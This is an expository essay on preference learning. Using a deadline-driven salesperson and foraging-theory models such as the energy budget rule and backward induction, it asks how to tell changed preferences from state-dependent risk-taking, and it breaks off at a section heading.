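# Telling changed preferences from state-dependent risk-taking in preference learning

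## Two explanations for taking more risk near a deadline

Preference learning means inferring what someone values from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. Economists infer values from purchases, psychologists from small gambles in the laboratory, and AI developers from people's verdicts on a system's answers. Because the learner never observes values directly, a change in behaviour can be hard to interpret. People and animals often take more risk when time is short or when they are behind on something they need. Their values may have changed, or the same values may favour a different choice in the new situation. Both explanations can fit the same record, but they lead to different predictions about what happens once the deadline moves or passes.

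Suppose, for example, that a seller earns a bonus if the month's sales reach 100,000 euros. Early in the month the seller takes sure deals, which are small orders from regular customers. In the last days the seller uses all the remaining appointments for long shots, which are large orders that usually fall through. If a sure deal brings in 5,000 euros, and a long shot brings in 20,000 one time in four and otherwise nothing, both average 5,000 and differ only in how much the result varies.

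### Measuring risk and value

A person is risk-averse if, of two options with the same average payoff, they prefer the less variable one, and risk-prone if they prefer the more variable one. The certainty equivalent is the fixed amount that the person finds as good as the variable option. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, subtract it from the average payoff to get the risk premium, which is positive for the risk-averse and negative for the risk-prone. If on the 3rd of the month the seller would swap a long shot with an average payoff of 5,000 for a sure 4,000 but nothing less, the premium is 1,000. On the 30th, still needing 10,000, the seller may turn down every sure deal below that amount, which would make the premium about minus 5,000. As Houston and Rosenström note, these measurements don't require knowing the seller's utility function.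 That makes the method convenient, but it also means that the move from 4,000 to 10,000 shows that the seller's attitude to risk has shifted, but not why.

Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, a person's choice can change because the probabilities change or because their preferences do. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how much the person wants it, and the person picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) gives the example of someone deciding whether to apply to a university. The applicant puts the chance of acceptance at 40 per cent and assigns a utility of 20 to acceptance, −10 to wasted effort and 0 to not applying. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2, so they apply. If the chance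 falls to 30 per cent, the expected utility falls to −1 and they don't apply, although their preferences haven't changed. They also don't apply if the chance stays at 40 per cent but the utility of wasted effort falls to −14, because the expected utility is then −0.4. An observer who sees only that the person didn't apply cannot tell whether the probability or their preferences changed.

A deadline can also cause this confusion, because it changes a person's situation without changing the odds of any single deal or the prize. Final utility is how much a person values each possible end result, once no choices remain. Induced value is the value of being in a given situation now, calculated from final utility, the options and the time left. If the seller cares only about the bonus, final utility is 1 with it and 0 without it. With one appointment left and 10,000 missing, a sure deal leaves the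 seller 5,000 short and is worth nothing, while a long shot reaches the target one time in four. The long shot is the better choice, and the induced value is 0.25. With two appointments left and the same 10,000 missing, two sure deals close the gap for certain, while opening with a long shot gives a chance of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.44. The sure deal is now the better choice, and the induced value is 1. A returned order that cancels one day's sale is therefore enough to make the seller switch from sure deals to long shots, even though the bonus matters just as much as before.

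Houston and Rosenström draw the same contrast for a small bird that needs a certain level of energy reserves to survive a winter night. The bird's final utility is the value of its reserves at dusk, which is zero below the critical level and constant above it. Its induced value is the value of reserves earlier in the day, which follows a smooth S-shaped curve because a bird that is short at noon can still catch up. A state-dependent risk attitude is a readiness to take risk that varies with a person's situation in this way while final utility stays the same, whereas a preference change is a change in final utility itself.

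Computer scientists write such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), models of step-by-step choice made up of states, actions, chances of moving from one state to another, and rewards. For the seller, the state is the sales so far and the number of appointments left, the actions are the two kinds of deal, and the reward is the bonus. Solving an MDP means finding the best behaviour for a given reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, and it needs an assumption about how reward produces behaviour, for instance that the person usually picks the better option. If the programmer leaves both the gap and the number of appointments left out of the state, the 3rd and the 30th become the same state, and no single reward function can clearly favour sure deals on one day and long shots on the other. The program can then only treat the late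 gambles as noise or as a new reward.

### Four explanations and what they imply for next month

At least four things could explain the seller's late gambles. The state may have changed while the seller's final utility stayed the same. The seller's taste may change temporarily, if the pressure of the last days makes a big win more attractive. The change of taste may last, if a few successful long shots leave the seller with a liking for them. Or the seller may make more errors when rushed, which would lower choice consistency, the reliability with which a person picks the option they value more, without changing the seller's values.

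| Explanation | Early next month | Late next month, when sure deals are enough to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| Same final utility, new state | Sure deals | Sure deals |
| Temporary change of taste | Sure deals | Long shots if the date triggers the taste; sure deals if being behind triggers it |
| Lasting change of taste | Long shots | Long shots |
| More error | Mostly sure deals | A more even mixture of the two |

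A lasting change is the easiest to catch, since it shows up as soon as the calendar turns. Error also leaves a trace. In a choice between two options, plain unreliability pulls the share of long shots towards a half and no further, so a seller who goes from one long shot in twenty appointments to fifteen in twenty has done something that carelessness alone does not produce. (Mistakes with a direction, such as persistently overrating the odds of a large order, are another matter.)

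A temporary taste for long shots, set off by being behind, is hard to distinguish from unchanged values because both predict the same choice in every cell of the table. Separating them requires a situation in which the seller is behind but long shots do not help. Suppose the seller is 30,000 short with one appointment left. Neither deal can earn the bonus, so a seller who gambled only to get it no longer has a reason to, and even a small commission on sales, together with ordinary caution about money, would favour the sure deal. A seller who has come to enjoy long shots when behind will still go for one. Both explanations may also apply to a real person, who might grow a little careless and excited while also responding sensibly to the gap.

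### What counts as a change of values

Distinguishing these explanations assumes that a change in values is more than a change in choices. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference by choice, with no reference to mental states. On that definition, the seller's preferences changed in the last week because the seller's choices did, and there is nothing further to find out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely not followed Samuelson, but Strohmaier and Messerli think many still treat talk of preferences as shorthand for behaviour. Strohmaier and Messerli reject this view because redescribing behaviour cannot explain it. The view also has a practical problem for preference learning. A learner has to predict choices in situations it has not yet seen, and it cannot do this from a list of past choices without some account of what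 produced them.

Strohmaier and Messerli therefore treat preferences as mental states and distinguish fundamental preferences from those derived from other preferences together with beliefs. For example, someone offered two lottery tickets is indifferent between them until they learn which one wins. Their new preference for the winning ticket is derived from an old preference for money. In another example, from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, whether a person prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want warmth or shelter. The seller's late preference for long shots is also derived, because it follows from wanting the bonus and knowing that they are 10,000 short with one appointment left.

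The first complication is that, for the statistician Leonard Savage's version of expected utility theory, Strohmaier and Messerli also count a change in the available acts, states or consequences as a fundamental preference change. Taken literally, this means that every cancelled appointment changes the seller's fundamental preferences. Ranking whole end-of-month results avoids the problem, because that ranking stays the same all month even as the seller's position changes. The second, more serious complication is that news can change a person's fundamental preferences as well as their derived ones. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who loses all taste for company after a letter brings news of a death. Similarly, learning on the 29th that the target is slipping might feed into the seller's calculation, or it might frighten or excite the seller into wanting different things.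 So tracing the shift to a piece of information does not show that final utility stayed the same.

The best-known argument for assuming fixed values is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people", and that economists should explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes. Without claiming to prove this, they write that it should be judged by whether it yields more useful results than allowing tastes to vary, which they think ends the inquiry as soon as tastes begin to matter.

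They assume that people's tastes are for "commodities" such as music appreciation, which households produce from purchased goods, time and skill. Each commodity has a shadow price, the cost of producing one more unit of it. A person who listens to a lot of good music becomes a more skilled listener, so an hour of listening yields more appreciation and the shadow price falls. The person then consumes more music appreciation, though their tastes haven't changed. With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and its shadow price rises because each use reduces the stock of "euphoric capital" on which future euphoria depends. If the user's demand is insensitive enough to price, heroin use grows even as euphoria declines. This account can be tested, because it implies that a tax should do little to reduce the use of a harmful addictive good by people already addicted to it, and should have a relatively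 large effect on the use of a beneficial one.

The seller fits this scheme well if we treat "making the target" as the commodity. Early on, sure deals are an easy way to produce it. When the seller has one appointment left and is still 10,000 short, no available sure deal is enough, and only a long shot can produce it. We can explain the switch to long shots without supposing that the seller has come to like risk.

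### Whether fixed values can explain anything at all

The worry about Stigler and Becker's approach is that it succeeds too easily, because any history of changing tastes can be redescribed as a single fixed taste over more finely described outcomes. Suppose a person's utility for an outcome x on date t is u_t(x), which can change over time in any way. We can then define U(x, t) = u_t(x). The function U never changes, because the date is now part of the outcome's description.

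In economics, state-dependent utility means that the same outcome is worth different amounts in different states of the world. For example, a thousand euros may do less for someone who is too ill to spend it. Savage's theory excludes this because, as Strohmaier and Messerli explain, it requires the utility of a consequence to be independent of the state in which it comes about. The seller in the worked example meets that requirement, since the bonus is worth 1 on every day of the month and only the induced value of being 10,000 short varies. If a seller instead needs the bonus more in months when the rent is due, one can naturally say either that the seller's values change from month to month or that the seller has always valued "a bonus when rent is due" above "a bonus when it is not".

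Utility is also harder to infer from choices when it can depend on the state. Suppose two people are betting on whether a client will sign. One gives it a 25 per cent chance and values money equally either way. The other gives it a 50 per cent chance, but values money half as much if the client signs and one and a half times as much if the client does not. For both people, probability multiplied by the value of money is 0.25 if the client signs and 0.75 if not. They will therefore agree on every bet about the client, and a learner cannot tell them apart from their bets alone. A learner that allows for state-dependent utility needs separate evidence about what people believe.

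Several writers have argued that some preference changes are real and can't be redescribed in this way. *Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) gives a formal account of such changes. In this account, an option has many properties, but only some are salient to the chooser at a given moment. The chooser's preference between two options depends on how they rank the salient properties. This underlying ranking, called the weighing relation, is stable. For example, a person who weighs health above sweetness picks a healthy, unsweet cake over an unhealthy, sweet one when both properties are salient. When only sweetness is salient, the same person picks the sweet cake, despite having learned nothing new about the cakes.

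They give three formal reasons why such flips cannot always be recast as new information. First, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, requires a person to have already given some probability to everything they later come to believe, so it cannot account for possibilities they had never thought of. Second, Bayesian learning narrows down the possibilities, which makes it hard to explain someone who switches back and forth between two preferences. Third, a person who only ever learns facts acts consistently over time, whereas a man fighting an alcohol addiction may refuse to enter a bar because he predicts that he will want to drink once inside. Dietrich and List also find it implausible to redescribe every change as information, because doing so credits people with beliefs and preferences over far more possibilities than they can have in mind.

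The point about switching does not carry over to deadlines, even though the seller switches from sure deals to long shots and back every month. That point counts against explanations in which a person gradually learns some fixed fact. The gap and the number of appointments left go up and down, so a seller with fixed values can return to the same state and make the same choice any number of times.

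A seller's wish to restrict later choices can help distinguish the two explanations. A seller with fixed final utility who plans ahead on the 1st will already endorse taking a long shot if they are 10,000 short with one appointment left, so they have no reason to give up that option in advance. A seller who expects a passing change of taste might want to give it up, and could ask the manager to block large speculative quotes after the 25th. Such a request is therefore evidence against the simple fixed-values explanation, although a seller who merely expects to be tired and careless might make it too.

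Strohmaier and Messerli reply to Stigler and Becker on other grounds. Heroin acts on the nervous system, and if preferences are states of the nervous system, it would be surprising if heroin changed none of them. The same goes for loss of sleep, brain damage and growing up. This argument is persuasive for heroin but weaker for deadlines, because stress may well be able to change a person's tastes in a similar way, but that isn't evidence that it did. They also deny that simplicity favors fixed tastes. A model with fixed tastes may need so many assumptions about hidden commodities and changing beliefs that a model with one change of taste is simpler. They quote the philosopher Richard Bradley, who finds the two sorts of assumption equally liable to be ad hoc. But they also warn that it is all too easy to invoke a preference change for whatever puzzle is at hand.

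Even Dietrich and List's own model can be redescribed so that the weighing relation is a fixed preference over options as the person perceives them, and only the perceptions change from one context to another. They note that the mathematics is the same under both readings, and they leave the choice between them to psychology. They are firmer that testing either reading requires a hypothesis that restricts the model, for instance about which observable circumstances make which properties salient, so that the model makes predictions that can fail.

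That seems the right answer to the original worry. The worry is sound for records of past behaviour, because U(x, t) fits any record perfectly. But U(x, t) cannot predict later choices, because it has no entries for future dates. The fixed-values explanation of the seller's behaviour becomes worth testing once someone has named the facts that are supposed to matter (the gap, the options and the appointments left) before looking at next month's choices. If those facts are the same on two days and the choices still differ reliably, the explanation has failed. Adding another fact to rescue it requires independent evidence that the fact matters.

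The claim that the seller's tastes changed should meet a similar standard, and research on how preferences depend on one another can help test it. Grüne-Yanoff and Hansson (2009), in the collection *Preference Change*, present the subject as a pressing and unresolved problem. Two of the leading formal models start from the idea that a person who changes some preferences must revise others to stay consistent. Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* compares Bradley's model, which builds on Bayesian updating, with Sven Ove Hansson's, which builds on a theory of belief revision. It criticises the Bayesian model as unrealistic and as leaving out an important mechanism of change. On the idea that both models share, a real change in how much the seller values large wins ought to affect other choices that involve large wins, including some unrelated to the bonus. If the seller's appetite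 for risk rises only at work, a change of taste looks less likely, unless the new taste is for something specific to the job.

### Why biology does not settle the matter

Biologists explain risk-taking in hungry animals with models in which the objective is fixed. In these models, natural selection favours behaviour that maximises reproductive value, roughly an animal's expected contribution to future generations through its survival and offspring. The best known of them yields the energy budget rule: a forager should be risk-prone when its expected reserves fall short of what it needs, and risk-averse otherwise. By analogy, a fixed objective may also explain why the seller takes more risk near the deadline.

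Natural selection favours behaviour that increases reproductive value, but the animal need not have reproductive value as its own goal. Houston and Rosenström separate explanations of why a behaviour evolved from explanations of how the animal makes its decisions. One bird could survive winter nights by keeping track of its reserves and the remaining daylight while always wanting the same thing. Another could survive because hunger makes variable feeding sites more attractive to it. Both might behave as the energy budget rule predicts in the conditions in which they evolved. If preferences are what the animal wants, the second bird's preferences change several times a day as it gets hungry, even though nothing has changed for either bird in terms of reproductive value. An experimenter could tell the birds apart by making them hungry when variable food does not improve their chances of survival.

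Houston and Rosenström adopt the zoologist Alex Kacelnik's terms for the two standards involved. Economic rationality means maximising some utility function, which describes whatever the chooser values. Biological rationality means maximising reproductive value, which one can define without knowing what the animal values. Choices that maximise reproductive value also maximise a utility function, namely reproductive value itself, but a person can maximise a utility function by consistently pursuing stamp collecting and have no descendants. The commentary *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* also reports a finding by Kacelnik, Schuck-Paim and Pompilio that an animal can do well biologically without being consistent in the economist's sense. Some animals sensibly try poorer sources of food to check whether conditions have changed, and their choices can then look circular, with A chosen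 over B, B over C and C over A. A preference learner that treated these choices as errors or as signs of unstable taste would be wrong.

Reproductive value is also the wrong thing to learn when the subject is a person. What the seller values depends on the seller's own goals, and an evolutionary explanation of why people gamble when they are behind would not settle whether those goals had changed.

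The word "risk" also means different things in different fields. *The two faces of risk* (Autzen, 2023) distinguishes risk as dispersion, meaning how widely the outcomes spread, from risk as the possibility of harm. Decision theorists usually mean dispersion, while doctors, engineers and most other people mean harm. For a bird with reserves to spare, the steady food source has both the smaller spread and the lower chance of death. For a bird that is running short, the variable source has the larger spread but gives the better chance of living until morning, so a bird that chooses it is seeking risk in the first sense and avoiding it in the second. The seller's last appointment has the same structure, because the sure deal is certain to miss the bonus and the long shot misses it three times in four.

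This helpfully corrects the picture of the seller as someone who has abandoned caution, but it does not test anything. Autzen measures harm by the probability of death and assumes a bird that minimises that probability, so the bird avoids harm by definition. The result also depends on the objective. Autzen describes two models by McNamara and colleagues in which an animal loses energy on average. If the animal acts to avoid starvation, it should generally take the steady option when its reserves are high and the variable one when they are low. If it acts to maximise lifetime reproduction, it should take the variable option at every level of reserves. A seller's choices depend on the prizes in the same way. If a second bonus is added at 120,000, a seller who has already reached 100,000 may start taking long shots with no change in final utility, contrary to the table above, which assumed a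 single prize.

Autzen also finds that economists usually treat a person's attitude to dispersion as a basic fact to measure and reason from, whereas foraging theorists derive an animal's attitude from its needs and circumstances. The designer of a preference learner faces the same choice. A system that stores risk attitude as a basic trait will record the seller's late gambles as a change of taste. If the system instead stores final utility and recalculates the attitude from the gap, the options and the time left, the same gambles may require no change in the seller's values.

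## Working out what unchanged values predict

Recalculating a risk attitude from the gap, the options and the time left requires a model of how the three combine. The simplest dates from 1981, when the behavioural ecologist David Stephens worked out how a small bird should feed on a winter's day if all that matters is surviving the night. As before, the bird survives if its reserves at dusk exceed a fixed requirement, R. It can feed in either of two places with the same average yield, but the yield varies more in one than in the other.

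### One choice for the whole day

Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, set out the derivation. The bird's reserves at dusk follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its probability of surviving is

1 − Φ(z), where z = (R − μ)/σ

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In words, z is the expected shortfall counted in standard deviations, and a negative z is an expected surplus. The lower z is, the better the bird's chances. Both places have the same μ, so only σ can alter z. If μ is below R, z is positive, and a larger σ pulls it down towards zero, which raises the chance of survival. If μ is above R, z is negative, and a larger σ pulls it up towards zero, which lowers the chance. Calculus gives the same answer. Survival probability changes with σ at the rate φ(z)(R −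 μ)/σ², where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. That height is always positive, so the sign depends only on whether μ is below or above R.

With a requirement of 100, the chances of survival are:

| Average reserves at dusk (μ) | Steadier place (σ = 5) | More variable place (σ = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Almost 0% | 2.3% |
| 90 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 110 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
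| 140 | Almost 100% | 97.7% |

A bird on course for 90 will nearly always die if it feeds in the steadier place, but has almost one chance in three of surviving in the variable place. A bird on course for 110 will almost certainly survive in the steadier place, so moving to the variable one lowers its chances. The energy budget rule is therefore to choose the variable place when the bird expects to fall short and the steadier place when it does not. If there are more than two places, the bird should choose the most variable in the first case and the least variable in the second.

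The derivation implicitly assumes that the bird picks a place at dawn and stays there until dusk, however the day goes. McNamara and Houston (1992) spell out this restriction in *Risk-Sensitive Foraging*. Real foragers can change their choice partway through, and so can the seller with a monthly target.

### Choosing again after every result

When a chooser can switch, the best choice now depends on what they would do later, so the calculation has to start at the deadline and work backwards, a method called backward induction. In an example game, each choice is between a sure 1 point and an even chance of 0 or 2 points, so both options average 1 point. The chooser's only goal is to reach the target, and the gap is the number of points they still need.

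Once no choices remain, the chance of success is 100% if the gap has closed and 0% if it hasn't. With one choice left, each option leads to one of those results. With two left, each option leads to a situation with one choice left, whose chance of success is already known, and the same method works for longer sequences. In the table, the chance after a gamble is the average of two earlier entries, the first for a loss and the second for a win. All entries are based on taking the better option in every later choice.

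| Choices left | Gap | Chance after taking the sure point | Chance after gambling | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50% | Sure point |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50% | Gamble |
| 1 | 3 or more | 0% | 0% | No difference |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100% | No difference |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | ½ × 50 + ½ × 100 = 75% | Sure point |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | ½ × 0 + ½ × 100 = 50% | No difference |
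| 2 | 4 | 0% | ½ × 0 + ½ × 50 = 25% | Gamble |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 100% | ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100% | No difference |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | ½ × 50 + ½ × 100 = 75% | Sure point |
| 3 | 4 | 50% | ½ × 25 + ½ × 100 = 62.5% | Gamble |
| 3 | 5 | 25% | ½ × 0 + ½ × 50 = 25% | No difference |
| 3 | 6 | 0% | ½ × 0 + ½ × 25 = 12.5% | Gamble |

With a gap of 2 and two choices left, taking the sure point both times guarantees success, while gambling first lowers the chance to 75%. With the same gap and one choice left, the sure point can't reach the target, and the gamble succeeds half the time. The seller switched from sure deals to long shots for the same reason. With a gap of 4 and three choices left, gambling first gives a 62.5% chance of success, compared with 50% for taking the sure point first, even though the target would still be within reach after the sure point.

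The energy budget rule also holds for a series of choices, as Houston and Rosenström confirm. Each choice brings in 1 point on average, so a player expects to fall short whenever the gap is larger than the number of choices left. Wherever the table shows that one option is clearly better, it is the gamble if the player expects to fall short and the sure point otherwise. In 1983, McNamara worked out the equivalent rule for a bird that feeds continuously. The bird should add its average gain over the time remaining to its reserves, and switch feeding places each time the total crosses the requirement.

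The ties come partly from slack and partly from the coarseness of the game. A player with a gap of 3 and two choices left needs one sure point and one win, in either order. McNamara and Houston report that when the gambles are large, models that count in whole units can produce patterns that come and go with the number of periods left. These patterns vanish when the gambles are less variable.

Being able to switch raises the chance of success. A player with a gap of 4 who had to commit to three gambles would need at least two wins, which happens half the time, while a player who can stop after a win succeeds 62.5% of the time. In McNamara's result, a bird whose expected reserves exactly equal the requirement survives with probability 0.5 if it has to commit to either place. A bird that can switch uses the more variable place when its expected reserves are below the requirement and the less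 variable place when they are above it. It survives with probability σ₂/(σ₁ + σ₂), where σ₂ is the spread of the more variable place and σ₁ that of the other. With spreads of 5 and 20, that is 80%, a larger gain than the player's.

A person with fixed values may even gamble at a worse average. Suppose the gamble pays 2 points only one time in four, so that it averages half a point. With a gap of 2 and one choice left, it still offers a 25% chance against none. In 1984 McNamara solved the general case for the bird. If the steadier option gains m₁ per hour with standard deviation s₁, and the more variable one gains m₂ with standard deviation s₂, the bird should play safe when its reserves exceed

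R − (hours left) × (m₁s₂ − m₂s₁)/(s₂ − s₁).

When the steadier option does not vary, s₁ is 0 and the fraction reduces to m₁. The bird should then play safe if the sure gains alone will get it through the night and gamble if they won't, whatever the gamble's average. So a large negative risk premium near a deadline, like the seller's minus 5,000, is not by itself evidence of an unusual appetite for risk.

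### What should follow a win or a loss

The model also predicts the order in which choices should come. The expected shortfall is the gap minus the number of choices left. Taking a sure point reduces both numbers by one, so the shortfall stays the same. Losing a gamble raises it by one, and winning lowers it by one. Someone who gambled because they expected to fall short is therefore further behind after a loss, and should gamble again while any chance remains. If a win puts them back on course, they should stop gambling.

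A player with a gap of 4 and three choices left has a shortfall of 1. If the first gamble wins, the gap falls to 2 with two choices left, and two sure points close it. If it loses, the gap is still 4 with two choices left, and the player can close it only by winning two gambles in a row. After winning the first of these, the player still has to gamble, because the gap is 2 and only one choice remains. Unchanged values therefore predict that the player will keep gambling after a loss and often, but not always, switch to the safe option after a win.

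Houston and Rosenström argue that, with repeated choices, the energy budget rule never predicts leaving the variable option after a loss. The opposite habit, which psychologists call win–stay, lose–shift, is common in laboratory animals and people. One might expect it from a chooser who is learning which option is better or coming to enjoy it. Two records with the same number of gambles can therefore support different explanations if the gambles come in a different order. Houston and Rosenström complain that experimenters routinely average many choices by the same animal, which discards this evidence.

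An observer has to know the gap before counting a switch against the rule. A player with a gap of 1 and two choices left can gamble without putting the target at risk, because a sure point on the last choice would still be enough. If the gamble loses, the player has only one choice left and should take the sure point. This switch looks like lose–shift but is consistent with unchanged values. Once the gap is more than twice the number of choices left, the player can't reach the target, so a final utility that depends only on reaching it predicts nothing about the remaining choices.

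### Why the value curve is smooth until the deadline

The table of survival chances also shows how the S-shaped curve of induced value steepens into a step by dusk, if the first column is read as the reserves the bird is on course to have at dusk. When the gain over the rest of the day has a standard deviation of 20, the chance of survival climbs gradually from 2.3% at 60 to 97.7% at 140. When the standard deviation is 5, nearly all of the climb takes place between 90 and 110. At dusk, when there is no more to gain, it takes place at a single point. The standard deviation of the total gain grows with the square root of time, so it has fallen from 20 to 5 when a sixteenth of the original time remains.

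(In the points game the curve has a corner at the top, because the sure option removes all doubt for anyone on course. When both options vary, as wild food does, the corner rounds off and the curve is a full S.)

The bend in the curve produces the risk attitude. Suppose a bird faces an even chance of gaining or losing 10 units, with a standard deviation of 20 still to come afterwards. If it is on course for 90, the gamble moves its chance of survival to either 50% or 15.9%. These average about 33%, two percentage points better than the 30.9% it has without the gamble. If it is on course for 110, the chance moves to either 84.1% or 50%, which average about 67%, two points worse than the 69.1% it has without the gamble. By Jensen's inequality, the average value of a gamble is higher than the value of its average outcome where the value curve grows steeper, and lower where the curve flattens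 out.

An S-shaped utility curve estimated from choices therefore doesn't show what caused its shape. Genest and colleagues found such a curve in 2016 for monkeys choosing between amounts of sweet liquid, and researchers have attributed it to thresholds and saturation in nerve cells. Houston and Rosenström point out that an energy threshold some way ahead could produce the same curve.

Houston and Rosenström also use the smooth curve to correct a mistake about the Arrow–Pratt measure, −u″/u′, which economists often use to describe risk attitude. It compares how sharply a utility curve u bends with how steeply it rises. Positive values mean risk aversion and negative values mean risk-proneness. Lim and colleagues maintain that the measure isn't well defined in Stephens's model, because a step is flat on both sides and has no slope to divide by. Houston and Rosenström reply that the relevant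 utility is the one that applies when the decision is made, while some of the day remains and the curve has a slope everywhere.

If the rest of the day will bring a normally distributed gain with standard deviation σ, and the bird is on course for reserves of m, the Arrow–Pratt measure, the standard economic measure of risk aversion, is (m − R)/σ². As dusk approaches and σ falls from 20 to 5, the measure goes from 0.025 to 0.4 for a bird on course for 110, and from −0.025 to −0.4 for a bird on course for 90. Each bird's measured attitude to risk becomes sixteen times stronger, although final utility has not changed.

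### How much is at stake in each choice

The energy budget rule predicts which option is better but not by how much. Lim and colleagues propose a gradual version that also measures the size of the advantage. They take the chance of survival with the variable option, subtract the chance with a constant option of the same average, and divide by the largest possible difference so that the units of fitness don't matter. For survival, the largest possible difference is 1, so the measure is the difference between the two probabilities.

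A constant option guarantees survival when the average is above 100. With a σ of 20, the variable option lowers the bird's chance of survival by 2.3 percentage points at an average of 140, 30.9 points at 110 and almost 50 just above 100. Below 100, the constant option guarantees death, and the variable option raises the chance of survival by the same amounts at the same distances from 100. Under the gradual rule, natural selection should produce the predicted attitude to risk when expected reserves are close to the requirement. When they are far from the requirement, selection is weak, and animals may be risk-averse, risk-prone or indifferent.

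Lim and colleagues use this to defend the energy budget rule against experiments in which animals did not follow it. The argument is partly right, because a departure that makes almost no difference to the animal is weak evidence against a theory of which choices are best for it. But far from the threshold, where the rule permits every attitude to risk, the animals' behavior can't support the rule either. Only choices with a lot at stake can confirm or refute it, and departures from it should become rarer as the stakes rise.

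Preferences are clearest close to the threshold only if the safe option is constant. If the options instead have spreads of 5 and 20, they are equally likely to meet the requirement when their average is exactly 100. The difference grows to about 29 percentage points when the average is roughly 9 units away, then shrinks at greater distances. If the safe option varies a little, an experimenter should therefore expect the clearest preferences at a moderate distance from the requirement.

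The gradual measure and the Arrow–Pratt measure can move in opposite directions. For a bird with a given spread still to come, the Arrow–Pratt measure, (m − R)/σ², keeps rising as the bird gets further ahead, while the survival at stake shrinks towards zero. The Arrow–Pratt measure depends on how much food the bird should give up to avoid variation, and a bird with plenty to spare can give up a lot of food with almost no effect on its survival. A learner that treats strong risk aversion as a sign that much depends on the outcome could therefore infer that the stakes rise as the bird gets further ahead, when they actually fall.

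McNamara and Houston had already defined the canonical cost of an action in repeated choices as the expected loss from taking it once and choosing as well as possible afterwards. In the points game, gambling has a canonical cost of 25 percentage points when the gap is 2 and two choices are left. Taking the sure point has a canonical cost of 12.5 percentage points when the gap is 4 and three choices are left. When the two options tie, both have a canonical cost of zero.

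Natural selection also depends on how often an animal meets each situation. McNamara and Houston describe calculations for a bird that has to survive many winter days and gains energy on average over each day and night. Near dusk, a bird with low reserves can be much worse off choosing the steadier option, but few birds are ever in that position. Compared with a bird that followed the best policy, one that always took the steadier option would die only slightly more often, while one that always took the variable option would die much more often. Selection for caution is therefore considerably stronger than selection for taking risks when reserves are low. This result applies poorly to the seller, who may face a demanding target every month and be behind for much of it.

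### What changes the prediction

The rule depends on where the chooser can expect to end up relative to the target, so it requires a deadline or something that works like one. A player who needs 10 points and has twelve choices left is a long way from the target but should take sure points. In 2014 the psychologist Sandeep Mishra proposed much the same principle as "take risks when you are far from what you want", for wants as well as needs. Houston and Rosenström reject it because low reserves alone do not imply risk-proneness.

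Suppose a bird can feed at any hour and dies only if its reserves reach zero. In each period its reserves rise by one unit with probability p and fall by one with probability q, where p is larger than q. If it starts with x units, the chance that it ever starves is (q/p)ˣ. A steady option has p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, and a variable one has p = 0.5 and q = 0.4. Both add 0.1 units per period on average. Starting from 5 units, the bird eventually starves with probability 0.03 on the steady option and 0.33 on the variable one. The steady option is better at every starting level, including the lowest.

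When McNamara and Houston allow for starvation both by day and by night, a bird that gains energy on average should avoid risk near dawn, whatever its reserves. Near dusk it should gamble if its reserves are low, unless they are so low that a bad hour would kill it before dark. Interruptions to feeding, such as snow, can have a similar effect to nightfall. In a 1985 model by Barnard and colleagues, the best policy is to play safe when reserves are very low or high, and to take risks at intermediate levels in order to build up enough to outlast an interruption.

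The rule is also less sharp above the requirement when a bird has several nights to survive. In a model of a single night, a bird gets no benefit from ending the day with more than the requirement. If more days follow, surplus reserves are useful the next morning. Houston and Rosenström note that the value of reserves therefore keeps rising above the threshold, but more and more slowly. A seller who can carry extra sales over into next month is in a similar position.

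#### A second threshold, and other ways to die

Animals also have to reproduce, which may require more energy than survival does. Lim and colleagues give an example with a survival threshold at 1 and a reproduction threshold at 3, each carrying half the weight. A sure 2.9 guarantees survival but rules out reproduction, so it scores 0.5. A variable option with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 gives a 97% chance of survival and a 46% chance of reproduction, so it scores about 0.72. The animal should therefore gamble, although it has far more than it needs to survive. If the average is 1.1 instead, the variable option scores only about 0.28 while the sure option still scores 0.5, so the animal should play safe.

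With two thresholds, an intermediate level of risk can be best. In an example from Houston and Rosenström, surviving is worth 5, surviving with immediate reproduction is worth 7, and the animal's average intake lies between the thresholds for the two. The sure option is therefore worth 5. A moderate gamble that guarantees survival and gives an even chance of reproduction is worth 6, while a wider gamble that leads to death half the time and reproduction otherwise is worth 3.5. Houston and Rosenström suggest testing the model by checking whether animals prefer intermediate variation, or whether their risk attitude switches twice as conditions improve.

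Predators and disease make no difference to the best policy if only starvation matters to the choice and the other dangers are the same for every option. They do matter once surplus energy turns into offspring, because an animal that waits may die before it breeds. The table gives the best policies that McNamara and Houston report for animals with no nightly deadline.

| What counts, and average energy balance | Low reserves | High reserves |
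|---|---|---|
| Survival only, gaining energy | Steady option | Steady option |
| Survival only, losing energy | Variable option, in some cases steady | Steady option |
| Offspring, gaining energy, starvation the only danger | Steady option | Steady option |
| Offspring, gaining energy, other dangers as well | Steady option | Variable option |
| Offspring, losing energy | Variable option | Variable option |

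When an animal can breed, has a positive energy balance and faces dangers other than starvation, it should do the opposite of what the energy budget rule predicts. With low reserves it should play safe to avoid starving, and with high reserves it should gamble because it is close to being able to breed. Autzen adds that when food is more plentiful, the animal should start gambling at lower reserves, since starvation is less of a threat.

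#### Conditions that persist

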